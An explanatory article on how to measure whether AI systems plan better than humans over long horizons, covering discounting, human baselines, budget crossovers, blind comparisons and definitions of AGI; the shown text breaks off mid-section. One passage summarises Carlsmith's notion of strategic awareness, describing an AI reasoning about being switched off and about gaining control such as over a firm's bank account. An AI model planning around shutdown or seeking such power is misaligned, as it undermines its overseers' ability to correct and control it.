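# How to measure whether AI systems outperform humans at long-horizon planning

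## What is long-horizon planning?

Long-horizon planning means choosing actions now to achieve results that depend on many later steps. A student does this when choosing a degree, as does an engineer ordering steel for a bridge that will open in four years. Computer scientists have written planning programs for decades, mostly for problems with well-specified rules, such as stacking blocks or scheduling a space telescope. The subject became more pressing when AI companies began to turn large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce text) into systems that work on a task for hours without a person directing each step. Much of the vocabulary for measuring whether such systems plan better than people comes from automated planning and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by collecting numerical rewards.

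### States, actions, plans and policies

A couple rent a flat in Leeds and have to move to Bristol by 1 September, twelve weeks away. The *state* is everything about their situation that affects what happens next, such as which leases they have signed, how much money they have, and what they have packed. An *action* is anything they can do to change the state, such as giving notice to the landlord or booking a van. Their *goal* is a state they want to reach, in which they are both in Bristol on time and their old deposit has been returned.

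A *plan* is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing them as events unfold, meant to reach a goal. If every action had a predictable result, the couple could follow a fixed list. But landlords withdraw offers and vans break down, so their plan needs rules such as "if the Bristol landlord has not signed by 20 July, take the short let instead". A *policy* is a complete rule of this kind, with an action for every state that might arise. Nobody writes out a full policy for moving house; people decide on a few branches in advance and improvise the rest.

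The move is a long-horizon problem because the couple must make choices long before they can tell whether those choices were good. Giving notice in June may look prudent for weeks. By August, the Bristol lease will have either begun or fallen through, and they will learn whether they have saved a month's rent or left themselves with nowhere to live.

### Four abilities that one score can hide

If the move goes badly, the couple may have predicted consequences poorly, for instance by believing that a reference check takes two days when it takes two weeks. They may have predicted well but chosen a poor plan because they never thought of the short let. They may have chosen a good plan but carried it out badly, for instance by forgetting to read the gas meter. Or they may have failed to revise the plan, keeping the original van booking after the moving date shifted. A test that records only whether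 they were in Bristol on 1 September can't distinguish these failures, and neither can a test that gives an AI system a single pass or fail at the end of a long task.

Researchers can test these abilities separately. *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests for language models, includes problems from Blocksworld, a simple simulated world in which blocks must be restacked. One task tests only prediction by giving the model a starting position and a list of actions and asking for the resulting state. Another asks the model to produce a plan, and a third introduces an unexpected change and asks for a new plan. In a verification task, the model judges whether a plan reaches the goal, misses it or contains an impossible step. Checking a plan is a separate skill, which a supervisor needs even when someone else does the planning.

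Execution is easy to overlook because people tend to find it dull rather than difficult. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolates it with a test that requires no planning. The researchers gave language models a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan in the form of these words, so the model only had to carry it out. All but the smallest models almost always got the first step right, but within 15 turns even the best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

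Those models had to answer without any intermediate reasoning. When Sinha and colleagues tested models that reason before answering, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. These scores are from 2025 and are now outdated, but the method is still useful because it shows that a system can fail even when it has been given the right plan. Sinha and colleagues argue that earlier researchers had mistaken such failures for an inability to reason.

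### Three ways to count a horizon

A *horizon* is how far ahead a plan must look, measured in steps, elapsed time, or the working time a person would need. The couple's move takes twelve weeks, and might involve 300 separate steps and perhaps 80 hours of work. These measures can easily diverge. Waiting two weeks for the reference check takes up a sixth of the elapsed time, but it is at most one step and requires no work.

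*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running AI agents, defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions, actions or interactions between its start and completion. This suits software, where a log can record every action, but the count depends on how finely the task is divided. Packing a kitchen could be one step or two hundred. Working time avoids this problem, because two people can roughly agree on how long the packing takes without agreeing on what a step is. It is also the unit of the task-completion time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability. However, this measure depends on whose working time is used, since an experienced remover packs faster than a novice.

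Chen and colleagues also distinguish a long horizon from context length and long-term memory, two properties of AI systems that often go by similar names. Context length is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and long-term memory is whether information from one step or session is still available later. The couple could get through a long move despite poor memories if they kept good notes.

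None of these counts measures how hard the planning is. Suppose one of the pair runs a small business and has to copy a thousand customer records into a new system before the move. At a minute each, that is a thousand steps and nearly 17 hours of work, but the plan is just to copy the next record until none remain. Giving notice before the Bristol landlord has signed takes only one email, yet deciding whether to send it may be harder than any other decision they make that summer.

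Length does make the copying hard in a different way. If each record comes out right with probability *p*, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, then the chance of copying *t* records without a mistake is *p*ᵗ. Sinha and colleagues turn this round to get the length *H* at which the chance of a clean run has dropped to a chosen level *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

With 99% accuracy per record, the chance of having made no errors falls to one half after 69 records. With 99.9% accuracy, this takes 693 records, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the error-free run about ten times as long. The couple would still have only a 37% chance of getting all thousand records right. Real models depart from this formula. In the experiments, models that didn't reason before answering made more errors when the text they were given included their own earlier mistakes, whereas people usually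 get better at a task with practice. Even so, a system could do far better on a long task than its predecessor just by being more reliable, without having any more foresight.

### The discount factor

Reinforcement learning has an exact way to express how far ahead an objective reaches. At each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores what has just happened. The aim is to maximise the *return*, a sum of all future rewards in which every further step of delay shrinks a reward by the *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

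*G* = *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …

Only the next reward counts when γ = 0, but as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. If the reward is 1 at every step forever, the discounted sum is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. This equals the undiscounted sum over 100 steps, so researchers say the *effective horizon* is about 100 steps. *POMRL* (2022), a paper on learning to plan, uses the term in this sense. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, reserves the term for the number of initial steps that carry half of the total weight, which is ln 2 / ln(1/γ), or 69 steps when γ = 0.99.

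| γ | 1/(1 − γ), in steps | Steps that hold half the weight | Weight of a reward 100 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 90% |

The 69 and 693 match the figures for copying records because both count how many times one must multiply 1 by 0.99 or 0.999 to reach one half. One can read γ as the chance, at each step, that the plan continues.

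Under both measures, rewards beyond the horizon still count, as the last column shows. Both measures also depend on what counts as a step. Suppose the couple's £1,000 deposit comes back after 90 days. With γ = 0.99, it counts as about £405 in today's decision if a step is one day, but far less than a penny if a step is one hour.

Changing the discount factor γ can change which option is best. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one branch of a fork gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. Its return is 50γ − 50γ², which rises to 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and falls to zero at γ = 1. The best policy takes this branch only for intermediate values of γ, because the 50 adds little when γ is very small and the later −50 nearly cancels it when γ is close to 1.

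A planner could instead look a fixed number of steps ahead and ignore everything beyond, as chess programs often do. Hutter describes how this can fail when the payoff for acting grows slightly with every step of delay. An agent that looks two steps ahead will always find that waiting once and then acting beats acting now, so it waits at every step and never acts. Discounting by a constant factor avoids this change of plan, because the best plan made today remains the best plan tomorrow.

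The best γ depends on the task and on how well the agent can predict what will happen. Hutter points out that for every effective horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. Five steps are enough for noughts and crosses but far too few for chess. But looking further ahead helps only while the predictions hold. *POMRL* analyses planners that must estimate from limited experience how their environment works, and finds that the best effective horizon is shorter with little data than with plenty. The couple are likewise right to plan the van in detail and leave next year's furniture for later. A high γ therefore describes what an agent is set to maximise and is not evidence that it plans well.

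### How people misjudge their own plans

To compare AI systems with people, we need some idea of how well people plan, and one of their weaknesses is well documented. The *planning fallacy*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named in 1979, is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go as planned while knowing that most similar projects ran late. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it.

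The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 calendar days, but they took an average of 55.5. The interviewer also asked when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. Those answers averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished by then. The averages leave out four students who had not finished when the researchers stopped keeping records two semesters later, so the real gap was probably wider. The guesses were still informative, since students who predicted a later date generally finished later (the correlation was 0.77).

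Smaller jobs also took longer than predicted. In a second study, students named one piece of academic work and one other task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they intended to finish within a week. On average, they predicted the academic work would take 5.8 days and it took 10.7. They predicted 5.0 days for the other tasks, which took 9.2. The students were on average 74% certain that they would finish the academic work on time, but 37% did. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, cites evidence of it in personal, academic and work-related tasks.

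Buehler and colleagues then had people think aloud while making their predictions. About 71% of the thoughts were plans for the task ahead, and 7% concerned past experience. In another study, the optimistic bias disappeared when the researchers told participants to connect relevant past experience with their predictions. People who predicted someone else's completion time overestimated it.

These findings concern forecasts of time, which are only one part of predicting consequences. A student can misjudge the completion date by a month and still have worked on the chapters in the best order. The participants were also undergraduates, not professional project managers. The effect of the instruction about past experience is the most interesting result for measurement, because a small change in conditions removed a weakness that had looked like a fixed trait.

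### Agents, harnesses and human baselines

Comparing AI systems with humans requires a *human baseline*, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. "Humans take twelve weeks to move house" is too vague to be a usable baseline because it doesn't specify whether the people had moved before, whether they had a checklist or could hire help, or how much time and money they could spend. First-time movers and a professional relocation manager would give very different figures.

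An *agent* is an AI model set up to act repeatedly, using tools and seeing the results. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. It may keep notes for the model when a task involves more text than the model can take in, or retry an action that failed. Chen and colleagues report that the harness, rather than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete, and that the same model finishes longer tasks in a better harness. They consider it an open problem to measure how much each contributes to the agent's ability. A test score therefore reflects the model and harness together.

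A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. It allows comparisons between AI systems and, with a human baseline, between AI systems and people. It covers only the tasks its makers chose, so a benchmark that consisted of copying a thousand records would provide very little evidence about planning.

### Why the comparison matters

Comparing AI and human planning helps people decide how much to delegate. The couple could hand the whole move to an AI agent, with authority to sign leases and spend their money. If it plans worse than they do, they should keep the important decisions and give it minor tasks, such as booking the van. If it plans better, they have good reason to hand over more, but they then need to know whether they can still check what it proposes.

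Better plans can be harder to check. An agent might advise the couple to give notice in June, before they have a lease in Bristol. That could be a mistake, or it could rest on a correct forecast of the August rental market that the couple can't make themselves. They can ask for the agent's reasons, but judging those takes some of the same foresight. If they wait to see what happens, the landlord may have let the flat to someone else by August. For the couple, a bad move would mean some lost rent and a miserable summer. A company that delegates a ten-year research programme, or a government that delegates the planning of a power grid, could wait years to learn whether the plan was sound, and would have spent most of the money by then.

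## What would count as planning better than humans?

The claim that an AI system plans better than humans is incomplete until testers specify which people serve as the comparison, which tasks both sides do, what budget each side gets, how reliable the system must be, and whether the test scores success or quality. Two careful testers who choose differently can study the same system and report opposite results.

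### Five choices behind any comparison

Public forecasts compare AI with different groups of humans. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of such forecasts, Elon Musk predicts AI "smarter than any single human", Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects systems "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks", and Anthropic itself uses Nobel Prize winners as the comparison. Some definitions of general intelligence use a percentile of skilled adults instead. For planning, the usual candidates are the median adult, the working expert, the best individual, and the team or institution. Beating the median adult at planning a power grid would prove little, since the median adult has never tried it. A grid operator with hundreds of specialists would be much harder to beat. The comparison also depends on which tools the humans can use. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long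 Software Tasks* (2025) took its human scores on research-engineering tasks from people who could consult AI tools, which may have raised those scores.

The choice of tasks matters because a system might beat depot managers at routing lorries but lose to them at deciding where to build the next depot. A single verdict on "planning" requires averaging over such tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, suggests in a review of capability metrics that an overall pass rate could be a fair summary if every task is equally valuable, or if the same tasks are hard for every system. Neither condition is likely to hold in a comparison of people and AI systems.

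*Budget* covers time, money, computation and the number of attempts. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined 289 software and cybersecurity tasks and found that tasks that take people longer also tend to need more computation from an AI agent. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and can understate what the system could do. Without a cap, a system could count as matching a £400 consultant even if it used a million pounds of computing, which nobody would pay for the same work. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI progress, avoids this by requiring the AI to finish at least as quickly and cheaply as a person.

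Reliability is how often the system reaches a given standard. METR points out that going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. One way to show this is to count nines, so that 90% is one nine and 99% is two. The worst runs matter more to a couple who will move house once than to a courier firm that plans a thousand deliveries a day and can tolerate a few failures.

Finally, a test can record whether a plan succeeded or how good it was. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* converted scores for quality into pass or fail. It counted an AI system as successful on a research task if it reached the average score of people who had worked on the task for seven to nine hours. This makes very different tasks comparable, but a system that just misses the threshold is recorded as failing, the same as one that achieved nothing.

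### An invented example

Suppose a firm with forty staff is moving its office from Leeds to Bristol, and a simulator gives any plan for the move a score out of 100. All the numbers here are invented. Each person works alone for the stated time. The AI system gets a computing budget of £50 for each of those hours, the same as an expert would be paid. The scores are averages over many plans.

| Budget | Median adult | Typical expert | Best expert | AI system |
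|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (£100) | 10 | 25 | 40 | 45 |
| 8 hours (£400) | 20 | 50 | 65 | 60 |
| 32 hours (£1,600) | 30 | 75 | 90 | 66 |

The AI system beats the median adult at all three budgets. It beats the typical expert at 2 and 8 hours but loses at 32, and it beats the best expert only at 2. Two newspapers could use correct numbers and still disagree about whether AI outplans experts, if one used the 8-hour row and the other used the 32-hour row.

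When the humans work as a team, the result can depend on whether the budget is measured in hours or money. Suppose four typical experts work together for one 8-hour day and score 63, which is less than one of them would score alone in 32 hours, because they use part of the day to coordinate. The team beats the AI system on an 8-hour budget, where the system scores 60, but loses on a budget equal to the team's £1,600 in wages, where the system scores 66.

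The averages also hide reliability. Suppose the typical expert's 8-hour plans all score close to 50, while the AI system's plans score 75 four times out of five and zero the fifth time, which averages 60. If a plan needs 40 to pass, the expert always passes and the AI system passes 80% of the time. In that case, a firm that would go bankrupt if the move failed should probably hire the expert, despite the lower average. If a plan needs 70, the AI system still passes 80% of the time and the expert never does.

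### Beating experts who have a fixed time

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), AI researcher Richard Ngo specifies two of these choices: which people to compare the AI with and how much time they get. He prefers a sliding scale to a single threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He defines a *t-AGI* as a system that outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when each expert has time *t* for each task.

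A one-second AGI would have to beat people at recognising objects in pictures, and a one-hour AGI at sitting exams or giving legal opinions. Extended planning first appears at one month, where Ngo's examples include founding a startup and supervising large projects. A one-year AGI would have to beat people at nearly everything, since he thinks people can almost always break longer projects into parts. He also defines a (*t*, *n*)-AGI, which beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (one year, eight billion)-AGI.

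Ngo chooses experts because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks that beating "most humans" at chess or coding isn't well defined. He sets no limit on the AI system's own budget because he expects that a system able to do a task at all will almost always do it with a negligible share of the world's computing. In the invented example, leaving the budget open makes a small difference. With £1,600 of computing, the AI system scores 66, which the typical expert would reach after about 19 hours if scores rise steadily with each doubling of time. So the system passes Ngo's test on this one task for any *t* below about 19 hours, even though it has spent more than the expert. The difference could be very large for a system whose score kept rising with more computing.

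To show that a system is a one-month AGI, testers would need a fair sample of cognitive tasks and many experts with a month for each task, and the system would have to beat most of the experts on most of the tasks. Losing on half of the sample would refute the claim. However, there is no agreed list of cognitive tasks to sample from, and a system could meet the standard by doing well on essays, software and exams while planning worse than experts do. Restricting the definition to planning tasks would fix the second problem, but testers would still lack an agreed list of tasks.

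A commenter on Ngo's post also objected that experts bring years of preparation to a task before the timing starts. The physicist Ed Witten could answer many questions about string theory in one second because he spent decades building the intuitions. The commenter suggested that the person should start out knowing only what appears repeatedly on the internet. Ngo replied that it is unfair to pick questions one expert happens to have studied, and that if the real task is a month of original research, his framework already treats it as a one-month task. That seems right for research but less suitable for planning, where an experienced relocation manager draws on every earlier move in her first hour of work, and nobody would want to hire her without that experience.

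Ngo also predicted different results for writing plans and for pursuing them, so one verdict on planning may not be enough. He thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at writing down effective multi-step plans for the real world. He meant any one person judged across many fields, not the best person in each. For instance, AI would write better business plans than any individual, averaged over every business that has hired McKinsey. On the same list, he predicted that the best humans would still be better at "robustly pursuing a plan over multiple days". He added that writing plans down doesn't get you very far, because the best plan is often to try something, see what happens and adjust.

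### Equal budgets and the crossover point

If both sides have the same budget, their scores can be compared directly. METR writes *s*ₐ(*x*) for the AI agent's score after spending *x*, and *s*ₕ(*x*) for the human score after spending the same amount. The agent *dominates* if *s*ₐ(*x*) is at least as high as *s*ₕ(*x*) at every *x* and higher for at least one. A stricter version requires a higher score at every budget. In the example, the AI system meets both standards against the median adult at the budgets tested. One budget at which people reliably score higher would refute the claim. Confirming it is harder, because a lead at every budget up to 32 hours could disappear at 40, and checking that requires paying people to work for 40 hours.

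When neither side is ahead at every budget, a useful measure is the *crossover point*, the budget at which human and AI performance are equal and the lead changes. *Expenditure Horizon* (METR, 2026) measures this point in money and treats it as a score for the agent. If the example's scores rise steadily with each doubling of the budget between the rows of the table, the crossover with the typical expert is at about 17 hours, or £830, and with the best expert at 4 hours, or £200. Crossovers also occur in real evaluations, such as RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

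The crossover can be used to track progress. Suppose the next AI system scores 50, 75 and 85 at the three budgets. It beats the typical expert at all three, and its crossover with the best expert has moved from 4 hours to about 20. If the crossover keeps moving to larger budgets on the same tasks against the same people, AI is gaining on people at longer work.

METR suggests that a system can win at £100 and lose at £1,600 because an agent may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement. The first run finds most of them, so running it sixteen times adds little. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* describes a related pattern. If one measures tasks by human working time, a person's cost doubles when the task doubles in length, by definition. The essay argues that AI costs probably rise at roughly the same rate at first, until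 a point beyond which even much more computing lets the system complete only slightly longer tasks. For better systems, it argues, this point comes at longer tasks. The essay's charts use invented data, so they illustrate a hypothesis about the shape of the curves.

The crossover's main weakness as a measure is that small errors can move it a long way. The typical expert in the example gains 12.5 points with each doubling of the budget, while the AI system gains 3 points per doubling above 8 hours. Suppose experts really cost £100 an hour, twice what the tester assumed. If the curves keep the same slopes, the crossover moves from £830 to about £2,100, roughly two and a half times as much. If the AI system gained 10 points per doubling instead of 3, correcting the same mistake would multiply the crossover by 32. METR also warns that the measure can be unstable when the two slopes are similar.

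How people and agents spend their time also depends on how much of it they expect to have. Someone with a week to plan the office move might spend the first day interviewing staff without drafting anything, whereas someone with one day would start a draft at once. Scoring a 32-hour attempt at the 8-hour mark could therefore understate what either people or agents can do in 8 hours. METR recommends telling both their time budget and how they will be scored, and says it isn't clear how large the effect is in practice.

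The method works best when progress is fairly smooth. If most of a plan's value comes from one insight that may take an hour or a month, both curves are hard to measure. Once an agent scores higher than humans at every budget, the curves no longer cross, but one can still compare the cost of reaching the same score. In the example, the newer system reaches 50 for £100, a quarter of the £400 the typical expert needs.

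### Blind comparisons of plans and outcomes

Most real plans have no simulator to score them. Judges can instead choose the better of two plans for the same task, one by a person and one by an AI system, without being told which is which. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, used this method for 220 tasks, with judges from the relevant occupation. The average comparison took more than an hour. The AI system's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judges preferred its work.

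An AI system would meet this criterion if it won clearly more than half of the comparisons, over many tasks and judges, and fail it if it lost most of them. The result also depends on how ties are counted. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, counts a tie with the expert as a success. That is sensible for deciding whether AI work is good enough to use, but it doesn't show that the AI is better, because a system that tied every time would get a perfect score.

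Judges also disagree with each other, and in *GDPval* human experts agreed 71% of the time. As a rough model, suppose one plan in each pair is better, there are no ties, and each judge independently picks the better plan with probability *q*. Two judges then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 71% when *q* is about 82%. Under this model, even a system whose plan was better in every pair would win only about 82% of comparisons decided by a single judge. Some disagreement surely reflects different tastes, and in those cases there may be no single right answer.

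AI judges are cheaper than human experts but often disagree with them. An automated grader agreed with *GDPval*'s experts 66% of the time. In a check for *Joules-to-GDP*, an AI judge and human experts agreed on 23 of 32 comparisons.

A planner's budget affects the result even when nobody can see it. Suppose one planner submits its first attempt and an equally able planner submits the best of three independent attempts. With no ties, the second planner wins 75% of the time, because each of the four attempts is equally likely to be the best. A blind judge would attribute this advantage to better planning.

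The most serious weakness is that a plan can persuade an expert judge and still fail, particularly if the judge shares its author's mistaken assumptions. Comparing outcomes avoids this, but someone has to carry out both plans under similar conditions, enough times for luck to average out. That is feasible for delivery routes, but the firm is moving to Bristol only once, so its managers can compare both plans beforehand but can see the outcome of only one.

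### When people can no longer find a better plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposes a much more demanding standard in the Arbital article *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. An agent is *efficient relative to you*, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. Epistemic efficiency means you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. Instrumental efficiency means its strategy always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best one you can think of.

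An efficient agent can still be wrong. Yudkowsky compares it to the prices of heavily traded shares, which can be badly wrong even though hardly anyone can reliably say in advance whether they are too high or too low. The thesis students in Buehler and colleagues' study were not efficient in this sense, because anyone who knew their average delay could probably have improved the next class's forecasts by adding three weeks.

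The same method works on an AI system. Testers can collect its forecasts of costs and finishing dates, look for a pattern in the errors, and check whether correcting for that pattern improves its next forecasts. If the correction helps, the system isn't epistemically efficient relative to the testers. If repeated attempts fail, that is decent evidence that the system is efficient relative to them, at least for the kinds of forecast they tested.

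In principle, one better plan is enough to refute a claim of instrumental efficiency, but confirming the claim is much harder. Suppose ten relocation managers study the AI system's plan for an afternoon and none can improve it. The system has passed the test only relative to those ten people and the time they had. A better manager, or the same ten with a week to think, might still find a better plan. The test also gets easier to pass as the judges get worse, and almost any plan would pass if the judges were weak enough.

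The failed search is stronger evidence for the plan if the ten managers are good at finding improvements. Suppose there is an even chance beforehand that the plan has an improvement that some person could find. The managers' failure lowers that chance to 9% if they would spot such an improvement 90% of the time, but only to 47% if they would spot it 10% of the time. The firm could estimate their hit rate by adding known flaws to good plans and counting how often the managers notice them, although deliberate flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

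Finding an apparent improvement doesn't settle whether the system is efficient either. If the managers prefer plan Y to the system's plan X, either the system made a mistake, Y has a flaw they missed, or X is better than it looks. Someone who assumes the system is efficient will always choose one of the last two explanations, so no mistake can count against it. A fair test has to determine what both plans would achieve and what the system was aiming for, since Yudkowsky's definition uses the agent's own preferences, which may not match the goal the firm gave it.

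Efficiency also differs from being better. A perfect noughts-and-crosses program is efficient relative to everyone, but a careful adult can always draw against it. A system can also be better than humans without being efficient. Yudkowsky notes that when chess programs were already far stronger than any human, an apparent mistake by one could still be a real one. Large companies achieve things that no individual could, but he points out that a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive whom investors had long considered a bad choice.

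Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the article that efficiency would be enough to bring about many interesting consequences, but almost none of them require it. An AI system could become very valuable, or very dangerous, while people could still improve some of its decisions. In his view, the only fundamental change at that threshold is in how hard it is for people to do anything useful. This seems a strong objection to using efficiency as the minimum standard for outperforming humans, but a weaker one to using it as the upper end of the scale.

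In an essay for Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra offers a more practical test, based on whether people still add anything. She defines *supremacy* as the point at which removing humans from a sector would raise its productivity. She thinks chess has reached this point, because a person paired with a chess program can do no better than defer to it on every move. *Parity* comes earlier, when losing the AI systems would slow the sector more than losing the people, though people may still be better at many important parts of the work. A company could test for supremacy on a small scale by running some projects without human planners and comparing the results. The result would depend on how well the company had organised its people, so an AI system could reach supremacy in a badly run firm just because removing the planners also removed unproductive meetings.

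### Planning as a capacity

All of these criteria rank a system against people. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) instead defines two properties of a system, to help identify when an AI system might have reasons to seek power. A system does *agentic planning* if it uses a model of the world to make plans for reaching its objectives and then carries them out. It has *strategic awareness* if the models it plans with represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Such a system could answer questions such as "What would happen if people tried to switch me off?" about as well as a person could, and would use the answers when planning. The proposed legal category of a "long-term planning agent" also depends on what a system can do.

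A system can have either property without outperforming humans. Carlsmith counts MuZero, a program that learns how a game works and uses what it has learned to choose moves, as an agentic planner, and a version that lost most of its games could still qualify. AlphaGo, an earlier program that plays the board game Go, also plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. A thermostat doesn't plan at all. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify as a planner on that basis alone, even if its plans would win every blind comparison, because it may not be choosing its words to advance any objective of its own. Carlsmith treats superior performance as a separate property, *advanced capabilities*, which means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or military strategy.

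An agent that changes its behaviour sensibly when the goal or the facts change would provide some evidence of agentic planning. A tester could tell an agent halfway through the office move that the Bristol building has no goods lift and see whether it rebooks the movers, orders smaller furniture and leaves the unaffected steps alone. An agent that kept the original bookings would have failed to plan in that case, though Carlsmith doesn't require a system to plan in all circumstances. Strategic awareness needs a further test of whether the agent understands how controlling the firm's bank account, for example, would affect what it could do later, and whether it uses that understanding when it plans.

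The weakness is that it may be impossible to tell from a system's behaviour which kind of system it is. Carlsmith requires only that a system do something close enough to planning to justify predicting its behaviour as if it were planning, and he says he doesn't assume this will be easy to tell. He considered it an open question whether AlphaStar, which carries out long and flexible strategies in the video game StarCraft, was planning in his sense or doing something else that worked just as well.

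## How do these criteria compare with definitions of general intelligence?

Definitions of AGI cover a much wider range of abilities than these criteria do. A routing program could plan lorry deliveries better than any dispatcher, at every budget, but be unable to write a letter, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. The definitions also differ in how much planning they require. Several leave it implicit, and one gives it a single point out of a hundred.

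### Universal intelligence

The most mathematical definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they write that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn this into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in the set *E*

Here the agent, *π* (pi), is any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, *μ* (mu), responds to each action with an observation and a reward. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. *E* contains every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's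 universal intelligence.

An environment's weight halves with each extra bit needed to describe it, so ten extra bits reduce the weight to about a thousandth. Legg and Hutter chose these weights because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

The horizon enters through *V*:

*V*(*π*, *μ*) = expected value of (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …) ≤ 1

Legg and Hutter first consider a discount factor γ, but any fixed γ gives too short a horizon for some tasks, and they want a single definition rather than one for every γ. They therefore drop the discount and cap the total reward at 1, so the relative value of early and late rewards depends on the environment. A reward that arrives after a million steps counts in full, because the sum has no discount or cut-off.

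Legg and Hutter illustrate planning ahead with a playground slide. At step *k*, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^(−*k*−4) or climb for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down at the next step, and sliding at step *k* earns a reward of 2^(−*k*). An agent that always rests collects 1/16 in total, whereas one that keeps climbing and sliding collects 1/3. They describe simple learning agents that choose the action with the highest expected next reward. Such an agent stays at the bottom except when it climbs by chance, even if it has a longer memory of past steps. An agent that adds up the next two expected rewards learns to climb. Planning therefore raises Υ although it isn't a term in the formula, and Legg and Hutter deliberately avoid listing the abilities that intelligence requires.

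They also distinguish good choices from lucky ones. In another example, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and gives the player each one they say "yes" to. The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. Saying "yes" is still the intelligent choice given what the player knows, and a dim player who says "no" survives by luck. This is one reason to judge a planner over many problems.

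Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The definition also has no human baseline. Legg and Hutter think people might not score very highly compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

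### Learning efficiency and levels of AGI

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and the experience it needed. This definition can reverse a ranking based on plan quality. A novice who plans office moves well after three attempts could count as more intelligent than a manager who needed thirty, even if the manager's plans are still better. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks apply the definition to unfamiliar puzzles. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, is meant to measure how efficiently AI systems learn skills in new environments, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

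Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, by Morris and colleagues, measures what a system can do, not how quickly it learned to do it. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises it, a "competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues treat generality separately from performance, so a system can be a virtuoso at one game without being an AGI at any level. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that sorting systems into only "narrow" and "general" is too crude. They propose five levels of generality, based on how many different tasks a system has mastered.

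*On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes Morris and colleagues' separate scale for autonomy, which runs from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. The scale is useful for assessing planning because a system that writes excellent plans for people to carry out could rank high on performance while they use it only as a consultant. This fits Ngo's distinction between writing a plan and pursuing it for days.

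### One point in a hundred

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its scoring on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. The scoring covers ten areas worth ten points each, and a system needs all 100 points to qualify as AGI.

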